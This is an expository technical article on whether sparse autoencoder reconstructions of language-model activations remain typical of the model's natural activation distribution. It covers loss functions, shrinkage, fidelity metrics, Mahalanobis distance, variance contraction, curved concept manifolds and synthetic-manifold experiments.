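# Do Sparse Autoencoder Reconstructions Stay on a Language Model's Natural Activation Manifold?

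## What an SAE reconstruction is, and what it means for an activation to be natural

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that approximates an internal state of a larger one, usually a language model, as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, use SAEs to find the concepts a model represents and to test what those concepts do. The sum almost never matches the original state exactly. Most evaluations of SAEs measure the size of this mismatch, but that doesn't establish whether the sum is a state the model would ever reach by itself.

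### Activations and their decomposition

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector of numbers per token through a stack of layers. This vector is called the residual stream, and each layer reads from it and adds its own output to it. Its value at one layer for one token is an activation. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studies a one-billion-parameter Llama model whose activations each contain 2,048 numbers. Researchers also fit SAEs to the outputs of a layer's attention and feedforward components, as *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does for the Qwen3 models, but the residual stream matters most here.

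Reading an activation's numbers one at a time tells a researcher little, because a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated concepts. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) motivates SAEs with the superposition hypothesis, which offers an explanation. Under this hypothesis, a model with activations of dimension *n* encodes far more than *n* concepts, each as a direction in the activation space. The directions overlap, but any one input involves only a few of them, so the interference stays small. If the hypothesis is right, researchers can read an activation by finding the few directions that make it up.

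### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE does this in two steps. The encoder turns the activation $x$ into a long code $z$, and the decoder turns the code back into a vector $\hat{x}$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry $z_i$ is a latent, and the matching column $d_i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its decoder direction, so the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is a fixed offset plus the sum of the active directions, each scaled by its latent. The difference $x - \hat{x}$ is the reconstruction error, which Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, treat as an object of study in its own right. The original form of training minimises

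$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

over a large collection of activations. One term rewards accuracy. The other, the sum of the latents' sizes, rewards a code made mostly of zeros, and $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate. Neither term refers to whether $\hat{x}$ resembles the activations the model produces in general; each reconstruction answers only to its own original.

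L0 is the average number of latents active per activation. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a widely used evaluation suite, gives 20 to 200 as the usual range. An SAE's full dictionary can have anywhere from thousands of latents to the 16 million that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained on GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*.

SAEs can keep L0 low in several ways. The L1 penalty above penalises the total size of the latents. TopK keeps the *k* largest latents and sets the rest to zero. JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold and sets it to zero below that, usually with a penalty on the number of active latents. Gated SAEs compute which latents are active separately from how strongly, and penalise only the first computation. The choice of method affects the reconstruction. Under the L1 penalty, an SAE gets a lower loss by making its latents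 slightly too small, which is called shrinkage. Rajamanoharan and colleagues illustrate this with one latent, a true value of 1 and $\lambda = 1$. The loss $(1-z)^2 + z$ is lowest at $z = 1/2$, so the SAE returns half of a value it could have reproduced perfectly.

### The usual measures of quality

Squared error, the average of $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$, depends on the scale of the activations, which varies between layers and models. Researchers therefore compare it with the error of always guessing the mean activation. The result is explained variance, in the form that *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses:

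$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x\rVert_2^2 - \lVert \mathbb{E}\,x\rVert_2^2}$$

In *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026) put the variance of the error in the numerator instead. The two versions differ slightly because variance ignores a constant offset. An SAE that shifted every activation by the same vector would score a perfect 1 on theirs. Cosine similarity, another common measure, compares only the directions of $x$ and $\hat{x}$, so it doesn't detect uniform shrinkage.

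Other measures require running the model with a substitution, in which the researcher replaces $x$ with $\hat{x}$ during a forward pass and lets the later layers continue. The loss increase is the resulting rise in cross-entropy, the average negative log probability that the model assigns to the actual next token. KL divergence, $\sum_i p_i \log(p_i/q_i)$, compares the original next-token probabilities $p$ with the probabilities $q$ after substitution. It can detect probability moving between two wrong tokens, which cross-entropy on the correct token would miss. Changes in how accurately an SAE reconstructs activations do not necessarily match changes in how well it preserves the model's output. For example, He et al. found that changing the target L0 of their Qwen3 SAEs had only a limited effect on explained variance, while a higher L0 generally brought the model's loss closer to its value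 without substitution.

Papers often convert the loss increase into a percentage called loss recovered:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H_0 - H^*}{H_0 - H_{\text{orig}}}$$

Here $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's ordinary loss, $H^*$ its loss with reconstructions in place, and $H_0$ its loss with the activation replaced by zeros. A perfect SAE scores 100% and one that always outputs zeros scores 0%. Setting the residual stream to zero midway through the model erases nearly everything computed so far, which makes $H_0$, and therefore the denominator, very large. Suppose the loss is 2.0 ordinarily, 12.0 with zeros and 2.5 with the SAE. Loss recovered is 95%, yet the model's perplexity, the exponential of its loss, has risen by about 65%. Gao and colleagues' 16-million-latent SAE scores 98.2% on GPT-4, but GPT-4's loss with the SAE in place is what they would expect from a model trained with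 a tenth of its pretraining compute. They prefer the compute comparison for that reason.

Researchers still have some reason to rely on closeness. Nobody knows a language model's true features, so every score is a proxy, and Chanin (2026) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that none of the SAEBench quality metrics he audited separated SAEs as cleanly as squared error did. Karvonen and colleagues call a good trade-off between sparsity and fidelity necessary but not sufficient, so their suite, SAEBench, adds tests of interpretability, concept detection and disentanglement. None of its eight metrics compares the reconstructions, as a population, with the activations the model naturally produces.

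### Three readings of "natural"

A natural activation is one that the unmodified model produces on ordinary input. A model with a finite vocabulary and a finite context can produce only finitely many activations at a given layer, so natural activations are, strictly speaking, isolated points. Researchers picture these points as filling out a smooth region, which they call the natural activation manifold. A manifold with fewer dimensions than the space around it has zero thickness, like an infinitely thin sheet in a room, so almost every approximation to a point on it lies slightly off it. By this strict standard, practically any SAE with nonzero error takes activations off the manifold, but so does rounding their entries to fewer decimal places. It is more useful to ask how typical a reconstruction is, and by what measure.

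Researchers also have to choose what counts as "ordinary input", and a vector that is common in one reference set may be rare in another. Luo and colleagues collected a billion activations from web documents and left out the marker at the start of each. Engels and colleagues dropped the first 200 positions of every context, because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily.

The *support* of a distribution is the region where samples can fall, and by this definition a vector is natural if it lies inside that region. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses the definition in a proof where the natural activations of one class fill a disc and anything outside the disc is off-manifold. The definition is clear, but it gives only a yes or no answer, and we don't know where the boundary lies for real activations. With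 a finite sample in thousands of dimensions, it is hard to tell an impossible vector from a rare one.

*Density* treats naturalness as a matter of degree, so a vector is more natural where natural activations are more concentrated. Measuring it requires a model of the distribution, the crudest being a normal distribution with the right mean and covariance. Luo and colleagues built a much richer model by mixing real activations with random noise and training a network to undo the mixing. Starting from pure noise, the network generates new vectors that were barely distinguishable from real activations in their checks. However, a vector can have high density without being typical. If 2,048 coordinates were independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the densest point would be the origin, yet practically every sample would lie about 45 units away from it. A reconstruction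 that shrinks towards the mean can therefore gain density while becoming less typical, so a sensible measure compares a vector's density, length and position with those of real samples.

On the remaining reading, a vector is natural to the extent that the model's later layers respond to changes around it as they do around real activations. Trained models damp small changes to their activations. A small change at an early layer barely affects the last layers, but as the change grows, they eventually shift abruptly. The region where the effect stays small is called an activation plateau. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) measures it by rotating an activation towards some direction, holding its length fixed, and recording the angle at which the change near the end of the model crosses a threshold. *Characterizing stable regions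 in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) reports that randomly initialised models lack such regions and that the regions' boundaries sharpen with training, which suggests that the regions reflect something the model has learned about its own activations.

These readings can disagree. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) drew random points from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of GPT-2's activations. The points are typical under this crude density model, but the plateaus around them were less pronounced than those around real activations. Conversely, a shift that carries a vector out of the support may leave the response unchanged if its direction has no effect on any later layer. A claim that reconstructions are "on" or "off" the manifold therefore means little unless it specifies the measure.

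### Close or far, typical or atypical

Closeness relates a reconstruction to one activation, its original. Typicality relates it to the whole population. The two can combine in four ways.

Users of SAEs hope for reconstructions that are both close and typical, but these properties don't prove that a decomposition is useful. Karvonen and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both point out that an infinitely wide SAE with a single active latent could reconstruct perfectly by holding a separate direction for every activation. Its outputs would be real activations, but it would explain nothing.

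An activation from another sentence is typical, because the model produced it, but far from the activation being reconstructed. Giglemiani and colleagues report that in an early layer of GPT-2 small, two activations from randomly chosen prompts lie about 40 units apart on average, when a typical activation has a length of about 56. Vectors that Luo and colleagues' network generates from noise are also typical but far, since they resemble real activations in general without reconstructing any particular one.

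The zero vector is far from the original activation and, in most layers, atypical. For a GPT-2 activation of length 56, it is 56 units away, which is not vastly farther than another sentence's activation, but the model would hardly ever produce it. So the zero-vector baseline in loss recovered probably does two kinds of damage, removing the model's information about the text and making it continue from a state unlike those that occurred in training.

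The subject is worth studying because a reconstruction can be close to the original activation and still be atypical. Suppose natural activations have a standard deviation of 10 along one direction and 0.1 along another. An SAE that errs by 1 unit along the narrow direction still explains 99% of the variance, but its reconstructions are ten standard deviations from natural activations along that direction.

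### Where it matters

Some applications of SAEs don't use the decoded vector. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend SAEs for discovering unknown concepts, such as those that predict which news headlines attract readers. This can be done with the latents alone, so an atypical $\hat{x}$ does not directly harm it.

In causal work, by contrast, a researcher alters an activation, for example by removing a latent, and runs the model on the result to see what changes. Gupte and colleagues describe this kind of intervention as the primary use of SAEs in interpretability. One SAEBench test encodes the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo", copies selected latents from Tokyo's code into that of Paris, decodes the mixture and inserts it into the residual stream. The test checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. Circuit analysis, which traces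 how latents at one layer affect those at later ones, may need decoded vectors at several layers at once. Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a concept's direction to its activations, and Luo and colleagues observe that the added vector often has to be at least as long as the activation.

All of this assumes that the altered state is "one the model could plausibly be in", an assumption that *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes for causal interventions in general. If the state is not plausible, the expected output may come from a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural activations.

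Such experiments also combine two possible departures from the natural manifold. Decoding may move the activation somewhere unusual before the researcher edits any latents, and the edit then moves it again. Finding that steered or patched activations are off-manifold therefore does not show that the unedited reconstructions were.

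## Why a close reconstruction can still be atypical: the theoretical arguments

In image compression, a reconstruction can have a small squared error and still look unnatural, as *Introducing the Perception-Distortion Tradeoff into the Rate-Distortion Theory of General Information Sources* (2018) points out. An SAE is also a lossy compressor, and there are four theoretical reasons to expect a similar problem. First, squared error ignores how widely natural activations vary in each direction. Second, the best estimate under squared error varies less than the quantity it estimates. Third, sums of straight directions can fit curved sets imperfectly. Fourth, a decoder can combine latents that no real text would activate together. These reasons rest on different assumptions, and the fourth concerns edited activations more than reconstructions.

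### Errors along thin directions

In the earlier example, an error of length 1 along the thin axis, where the standard deviation is 0.1, left 99% of the variance explained but put the reconstruction ten standard deviations out. An error of the same length along the wide axis, where the standard deviation is 10, also leaves 99% of the variance explained, but it is only 0.1 standard deviations long, so the reconstruction would look like an ordinary activation.

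Mahalanobis distance tells the two cases apart. It measures how far a vector lies from the mean after dividing the deviation along each principal axis by the standard deviation there. The general formula, as *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* (2018) gives it, is

$$D_M(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the reference set, here the natural activations. If the original activation sits at the mean, the errors along the wide and thin axes give distances of 0.1 and 10. For a normal distribution the density falls by a factor of $e^{-D_M^2/2}$, which leaves 99.5% of the peak density in one case and about $2 \times 10^{-22}$ of it in the other.

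Such an error can be hard to detect from the total Mahalanobis distance when activations have thousands of dimensions. For normally distributed activations in $d$ dimensions, $D_M^2$ has a mean of $d$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2d}$, which is about 91 when $d = 4{,}096$. Moving an activation by ten standard deviations along one thin axis adds 100 on average, only slightly more than one standard deviation of $D_M^2$. A researcher would have to check the directions separately to notice the error.

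Real activations are often about as lopsided as the example. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, examined the middle layers of ten language models and found that between 70% and 99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction. The cause is massive activations, which are enormous values in a few coordinates at a few tokens. If $w_1$ is the dominant direction's share of the variance and FVU is the fraction of variance that an SAE leaves unexplained, then

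$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{\text{dominant}} + (1 - w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$$

Their SAEs reproduced the dominant direction almost perfectly, so the overall score barely reflected how well they reproduced the other directions. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance in the other 3,583 directions unexplained. The gap between the two scores depends on which data researchers keep and how they scale it. For Qwen Scope, a published set of SAEs, the unexplained share of variance outside the dominant direction was typically about 99 times the total unexplained share, but excluding the roughly 0.8% of activations with extreme lengths reduced this ratio to about 1.03.

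An SAE can neglect thin directions because using latents to capture them reduces squared error only slightly. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, describe an extreme form of this in TopK SAEs. When a few directions hold most of the variance, most latents are dead, meaning they never rank among the $k$ largest on any input and so never activate. However, they saw this mainly in protein and genomic models, and for every language model they tested, they could train SAEs with no such dead latents.

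An SAE that ignored a thin direction and always returned the mean there would have a root-mean-square error of only one standard deviation along it, so neglect alone doesn't put a reconstruction ten standard deviations out. If errors are spread in proportion to the natural variation, the 33% that Delisle and Tan report corresponds to roughly 0.57 standard deviations. To produce a displacement of ten, the SAE has to add variation along the thin axis that natural activations lack. A slightly misaligned decoder direction could do this. If a latent has a value of 10 and its direction tilts 5.7 degrees away from the wide axis, it contributes one unit along the thin one. Training penalizes the tilt because the extra unit counts as error, but the tilt may persist if the same latent has to help reconstruct many different activations.

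An error along a low-variance direction matters only if that direction matters to the model, and Mahalanobis distance doesn't measure whether it does. Whitening rescales activations so that every direction has the same variance, and ordinary distance after whitening equals Mahalanobis distance before it. In *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, Sarawatula and Klindt (2025) trained SAEs on whitened activations from Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. For TopK SAEs, whitening lowered explained variance from 0.837 to 0.794 and loss recovered from 0.990 to 0.968. They suggest that some of the directions may be noise, and that the SAE wastes capacity on them after whitening.

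### Variance lost by averaging

An SAE's code usually holds less information than the activation, so many different activations can share a code, or nearly so. The decoder has to return one vector for all of them. The vector with the least expected squared error is their average, the conditional mean $\mathbb{E}[x \mid z]$. To see this, take any other decoder $g(z)$ and split its error:

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert x - g(z)\rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\lVert x - \mathbb{E}[x \mid z]\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert \mathbb{E}[x \mid z] - g(z)\rVert^2$$

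Only the last term depends on $g$, and it vanishes when $g(z)$ is the conditional mean. Averaging removes whatever variation remained among activations with the same code. If $\hat{x}$ is the conditional mean, the law of total covariance gives

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\hat{x}) = \mathrm{Cov}(x) - \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Cov}(x \mid z)]$$

The subtracted term is never negative, so reconstructions vary no more than natural activations in any direction, and they vary less in directions where the code loses information. The total variance of the reconstructions, as a fraction of the total variance of natural activations, equals the explained variance $R^2$.

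This result limits the thin-direction argument. If an SAE's decoder returns conditional means, the covariance of the error is $\mathrm{Cov}(x) - \mathrm{Cov}(\hat{x})$, so the root-mean-square error in any direction is at most the standard deviation of natural activations in that direction. Errors of ten standard deviations along a thin direction can therefore be typical only if the decoder does not return conditional means.

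An average of natural activations can still be unnatural. If activations along some direction cluster at $-1$ and $+1$ and the code doesn't record which cluster an activation came from, the best reconstruction is 0, where no natural activation lies. Even with a single smooth cluster, the reconstructions are too short. Suppose natural activations follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 in each of $d$ dimensions and an SAE explains 90% of the variance, losing the same share in every direction. The squared length of a natural activation averages $d$ with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2d}$, while that of a reconstruction averages $0.9d$. In units of the natural standard deviation, the drop is

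$$\frac{(1 - R^2)\,d}{\sqrt{2d}} = (1 - R^2)\sqrt{d/2}$$

This drop is 0.7 standard deviations in 100 dimensions and 4.5 in 4,096. In 4,096 dimensions the reconstructions are only about 5% shorter than the activations (60.7 units against 64), but natural lengths vary so little that the two populations barely overlap. At 99% explained variance, the drop in 4,096 dimensions is 0.45 standard deviations, too small to detect from one vector.

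Those figures exaggerate the effect for real models, whose activations don't spread evenly over all their dimensions. The right replacement for $d$ is the participation ratio, an effective number of dimensions that *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) defines from the variances $\lambda_i$ along the principal axes:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_i \lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

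The participation ratio (PR) equals $d$ when all the variances are equal and 1 when one direction has all the variance. For a normal distribution, squared distance from the mean averages $\sum_i \lambda_i$ and has variance $2\sum_i \lambda_i^2$, so the drop in standard deviations is $(1-R^2)\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}/2}$. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) reports that the variances in language models follow a power law, $\lambda_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$. If we take $\alpha = 1$ for illustration, 4,096 dimensions have a participation ratio of about 48, and the drop at 90% explained variance is 0.5 standard deviations, compared with 4.5 when all the variances are equal. When one direction has at least 70% of the variance, as in Delisle and Tan's models, the participation ratio is at most about 2. Total length is then almost useless for detecting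 contraction, and a researcher would do better to remove the dominant direction before measuring.

However, a compressor that minimises squared error would keep the wide directions and sacrifice the thin ones, rather than lose the same share of each. In the power-law example, principal component analysis can keep 90% of the variance with about 1,680 of the widest axes, and its reconstructions don't vary at all along the remaining 2,400 or so. Their squared Mahalanobis distance averages around 1,680, while that of natural activations averages 4,096 with a standard deviation of 91. These reconstructions are atypical because they are far too close to the mean. An SAE chooses its directions anew for each activation, so it wouldn't produce such a sharp cutoff, but minimising squared error still favours the wide directions.

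How much accuracy would it cost to restore the lost variation? *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (2017), in which Blau and Michaeli studied image restoration, shows that the estimate with the least error generally doesn't have the natural distribution. Drawing at random from the originals compatible with the available information does give that distribution, at twice the squared error. Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, derived the exact price:

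$$D(P) = D^* + \big[(P^* - P)_+\big]^2$$

Here $D^*$ is the smallest possible squared error, $P^*$ is the distance between the distribution of the least-error estimates and the natural one, and $P$ is the distance one is willing to accept. The subscript plus means that negative values count as zero. The distance is Wasserstein-2, also called the Fréchet distance for normal distributions. It is used to compare reconstructions with activations as populations.

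In the evenly spread example with 4,096 dimensions, $D^*$ is 409.6 and $P^*$ is 3.3. Multiplying every reconstruction by 1.054 matches the natural distribution perfectly and raises the error to 420.4, so explained variance drops from 90% to 89.7%. The error increases much more in the axis-dropping example, because no multiplication can restore variation that is entirely gone. The decoder would have to add random noise along the flat axes, which would double the error to 20% of the variance. The error added by undoing contraction therefore depends on whether the code retains some information about every direction.

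Trained SAEs only approximate the conditional mean. Their decoders are linear in the latents, and training may not find the best solution. A weaker condition is enough for contraction in length, though. Rajamanoharan and colleagues define the relative reconstruction bias

$$\gamma = \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert \hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}[\hat{x}\cdot x]}$$

so that $1/\gamma$ is the factor by which one should multiply all reconstructions to minimise their error. If $\gamma = 1$, no rescaling helps, and it follows that $\mathbb{E}\lVert\hat{x}\rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\lVert x\rVert^2 - \mathbb{E}\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2$. Any such SAE with some error produces reconstructions with a smaller mean squared length than the activations.

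The L1 penalty shrinks reconstructions further. Averaging contracts them because this lowers the error, but the penalty contracts them even though this raises the error. In the one-latent case, the penalty lowers an ideal value of $a$ to $a - \lambda/2$, or to zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 0.2$, a latent of 1 becomes 0.9, a latent of 0.2 becomes 0.1, and anything below 0.1 becomes zero. *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (Deng, Tao and Benton, 2023) uses the same correction in its sparse-coding algorithm. Consistent with this shrinkage, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that $\gamma$ was below 1 for SAEs with the ordinary L1 penalty and fell further as the penalty grew, but was close to 1 for Gated SAEs.

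Gao and colleagues devised a more direct test. It keeps the decoder and the choice of active latents fixed and adjusts only the latents' sizes to minimise the error. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) repeats this test. The sizes in an L1-trained SAE rose by nearly a quarter on average, which closed 91% of the reconstruction gap, while the average size in a TopK SAE did not change. A TopK SAE therefore avoids the L1 penalty's bias, but it still averages over whatever its code does not record.

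Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, uses JumpReLU and has no L1 penalty. Engels and colleagues still found that its reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the activations, a loss of around 19% in squared length. An unbiased SAE ($\gamma = 1$) would show the same loss if its squared error were 19% of the activations' mean squared length. Shorter reconstructions therefore don't prove that an SAE is biased, but they are less typical in length.

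### Straight directions and curved sets

Some concepts seem to occupy curves or surfaces in activation space, with nearby points standing for similar values. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, plotted activations from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B for ages, temperatures, days and colours, and saw smooth, often curved shapes. When they gradually moved an activation from the centre of the "Wednesday" activations to the centre of the "Thursday" ones, the model's output probabilities changed smoothly. An SAE has to build these shapes from straight decoder directions.

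Suppose a concept's activations lie on a circle of radius 1, and an SAE has twelve decoder directions spaced 30 degrees apart around it. The SAE reconstructs each activation as the closest weighted average of the two nearest directions. Each reconstruction then lies on the chord between those two directions, and the chord's midpoint is $1 - \cos 15^\circ = 0.034$ inside the circle. The SAE explains 99.94% of the variance, but nearly every reconstruction is off the circle.

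With one active latent instead of two, explained variance drops to 97.7%. The reconstruction can be up to 0.26 away from its original, because it has to lie along one of the twelve directions, but it is still never more than 0.034 from the circle. The extra error runs mostly around the circle, so the reconstructions are much less accurate but hardly less typical, measured by distance to the circle.

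Whether a gap of 0.034 is large depends on how close natural activations stay to the circle. If their distance from the centre has a standard deviation of 0.001, the chord's midpoint is 34 standard deviations away, but with a standard deviation of 0.1 it is well within the normal range. For directions $\Delta$ radians apart, the gap is approximately $\Delta^2/8$, so it shrinks quickly as the SAE adds latents. Doubling the number of directions reduces it to about 0.009. The number of latents needed to keep the same spacing grows exponentially with the number of dimensions of the surface.

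A more serious weakness in the argument is that the decoder doesn't force the two weights to sum to one. At the midpoint, weights that sum to 1.035 would put the reconstruction exactly on the circle. Even three directions 120 degrees apart are enough, because every point on the circle is a non-negative combination of two of them. A TopK SAE that can use at least two active latents for this concept could therefore reproduce the circle perfectly. Bhalla and colleagues call this kind of solution "capture", in which a small, fixed group of latents spans a flat subspace that contains the whole curve.

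Capture incurs a larger L1 penalty. With three directions, the latents representing a point midway between two of them must sum to 2, while with twelve directions they need only sum to 1.035. That may explain why the L1-trained SAEs in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) lowered their loss slightly by covering a circle with many specialised latents, an arrangement known as tiling. The penalty also shrinks each sum below the value needed to reach the circle, and this shrinkage, more than the straightness of the directions, leaves the reconstruction inside. Capture also requires that the SAE can activate enough latents at once for every curved concept present in the text. Bhalla and colleagues found that SAEs tend to mix capture and tiling. Experiments on artificial manifolds can directly measure the resulting gap between reconstruction and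 manifold, because the true shape is known.

### Combinations that never occur

A decoder doesn't restrict which latents can occur together. It accepts any non-negative values, and Bhalla and colleagues describe its possible outputs as a cone, so if it can produce a vector, it can also produce that vector at ten times the length (measured from the decoder's offset). An SAE with 16,384 latents has about $10^{146}$ possible sets of 50 active ones. Running a model on a hundred trillion tokens could produce at most $10^{14}$ of these sets at any one layer.

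In the circle example, two latents can each be ordinary alone but unrealistic in combination. If their directions are 90 degrees apart and both take the value 1, their sum has a length of 1.41 and lies well outside the circle. If their directions are opposite, they cancel and the sum lies at the centre, where there are no natural activations either. These combinations are unrealistic because the concept can have only one value at a time, and the decoder cannot enforce that.

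Being able to write a vector as a sparse sum also doesn't prove much, because sparse coding can decompose even Gaussian noise. Deng and colleagues used such noise as a control and found that the token embeddings of language models were much sparser by their measure, which supports the idea that activations consist of relatively few features.

Reconstructions may not contain such combinations, because the encoder is a fixed function of the activation and natural activations reach only a tiny part of the decoder's range. In *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) list as one strength of SAEs that the set of active latents adapts to the input, which lets the encoder distinguish activations from different manifolds. When latents tile a curve, those for distant parts of it seldom fire together. Researchers who switch latents on by hand or draw them at random bypass the encoder,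 so experiments on the resulting vectors test what the decoder can produce rather than its ordinary output.

Removing a latent can also leave a combination of latents that the encoder would not have produced. Delisle and Tan found between 38 and 106 latents in each of their TopK SAEs that together reconstruct the dominant direction of variance. The decoder directions of these latents are mostly perpendicular to it. If the squared cosine between a decoder direction and the dominant direction is 0.1, a value in the middle of the range they describe, each unit along the dominant direction comes with three units perpendicular to it. The perpendicular parts can cancel as long as the whole group is active. Delisle and Tan also found that removing only the perpendicular part of a latent's contribution raised the model's loss by 88–100% as much as removing the whole latent, on average over the 50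 most important latents in each of four models. This suggests that most of the damage came from breaking the cancellation.

An encoder could do similar damage on real input by omitting one latent from a group, for instance one that just misses the TopK cut. But the residue would add to the reconstruction error, so training would discourage such omissions. The decoder's freedom therefore gives strong reason to distrust edited codes, but only weak reason to distrust unedited reconstructions.

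### How small an error has to be

All four arguments concern where a reconstruction lies, but an atypical position need not change the model's output much. A transformer computes a continuous function of its activations, so for any tolerated change in output, there is some distance from the original activation within which every vector keeps the output inside that tolerance. A reconstruction within that distance will behave like the original even if it is many standard deviations outside the natural range along an axis where natural activations vary little. This objection is correct, but continuity alone doesn't determine how large that distance is.

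SAE errors are larger than the usual scores indicate, because explained variance is based on squared lengths. An SAE that explains 90% of the variance leaves an error about 32% as long as the activation's typical distance from the mean. At 99% the error is 10% as long, and reducing it to 1% would require an explained variance of 99.99%.

The effect of an error depends on its direction as well as its length. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) estimates how small changes travel through Llama 3.1 8B by multiplying the derivatives of its layers. Of 4,096 directions at the first layer, only about seven appreciably affect the final state. A random error would have about 4% of its length in a seven-dimensional subspace, so an error entirely within that subspace would have roughly 24 times the effect of a random one of the same size. The number of effective directions is larger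 from later layers, with about 436 for the last layer alone. Derivatives describe only very small changes, and an error a third as long as the activation's deviation from the mean may be much too large for them to describe. Still, any single threshold on squared error that guaranteed an error was harmless would be far too strict for most directions.

Wider SAEs won't necessarily eliminate the error either. Engels and colleagues divided the error into a part that a linear function of the activation can predict and a remainder. In the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, the unexplained variance due to the remainder stayed roughly constant as the SAEs grew at a fixed L0. When they added either part of the error back to the reconstruction in the 9B model, it recovered a share of the lost performance roughly in line with its size. The errors of these SAEs are therefore still large enough to hurt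 performance, but this doesn't show that the reconstructions are atypical, because missing information would raise the loss even if every reconstruction were a typical activation.

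## Tests on artificial data whose true geometry is known

Nobody has a formula for a language model's natural activation manifold, so researchers can measure how far a reconstruction lies from its original but can only estimate how far it lies from the manifold. Artificial data removes this obstacle. The experimenter defines a set $\mathcal{M}$, draws vectors from it and trains an SAE on them. The distance from a reconstruction to the set is then an exact quantity:

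$$\mathrm{dist}(\hat{x}, \mathcal{M}) = \min_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert \hat{x} - m \rVert \;\le\; \lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert$$

The inequality holds because the original $x$ belongs to $\mathcal{M}$, so the nearest point of $\mathcal{M}$ can't be farther from the reconstruction than $x$ is. A small reconstruction error therefore guarantees that the reconstruction is close to the manifold. A reconstruction with a large error may still lie on the manifold, but in a different part of it from $x$.

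### Mixtures of known manifolds

Bhalla and colleagues built the dataset best suited to this measurement. They started from 48 manifolds, six each of eight types of shape: circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls (sheets rolled into a spiral), helices, flat discs and line segments. The six variants of each type have different radii, widths or lengths. Each manifold has an intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates that locate a point on it, and an embedding dimension, the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains it. The two dimensions are 1 and 2 for a circle, 2 and 3 for a sphere, and 2 and 4 for the tori in this dataset.

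They rescaled every manifold to a typical size of 1 and placed it in a randomly oriented subspace of a 128-dimensional space. To make each artificial activation, they picked four of the 48 manifolds at random, drew a random point on each, summed the four vectors and added noise with standard deviation 0.00001 to each coordinate. They then trained nine TopK SAEs, each with 512 latents, on two million of these activations. Each SAE had a different limit on the number of active latents, from 3 to 25.

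Their formal definition of capture requires a single group of latents $S^*$, no larger than the embedding dimension, to reconstruct every point of the manifold to within a precision $\varepsilon$:

$$\Big\lVert x_m - \sum_{i \in S^*} z_i(x_m)\, d_i \Big\rVert \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } x_m \in \mathcal{M}$$

They scored this with a restricted $R^2$. For each manifold, they took the samples that included it and chose the few decoder directions that best explained its known contribution. They then set all other latents to zero, decoded the remaining ones and computed how much of the contribution's variance the result explained. A score near 1 means that a small group of latents explains nearly all of that variance.

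The score was highest for SAEs with about four active latents and fell with fewer or more. SAEs with fewer tended towards shattering, in which different latents cover different patches of a manifold. Those with more showed dilution, in which many partly redundant latents fire at every point and no compact group accounts for the whole shape. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a plain-language account from the company where much of the team works, compares the latents under capture to a coordinate system for the manifold.

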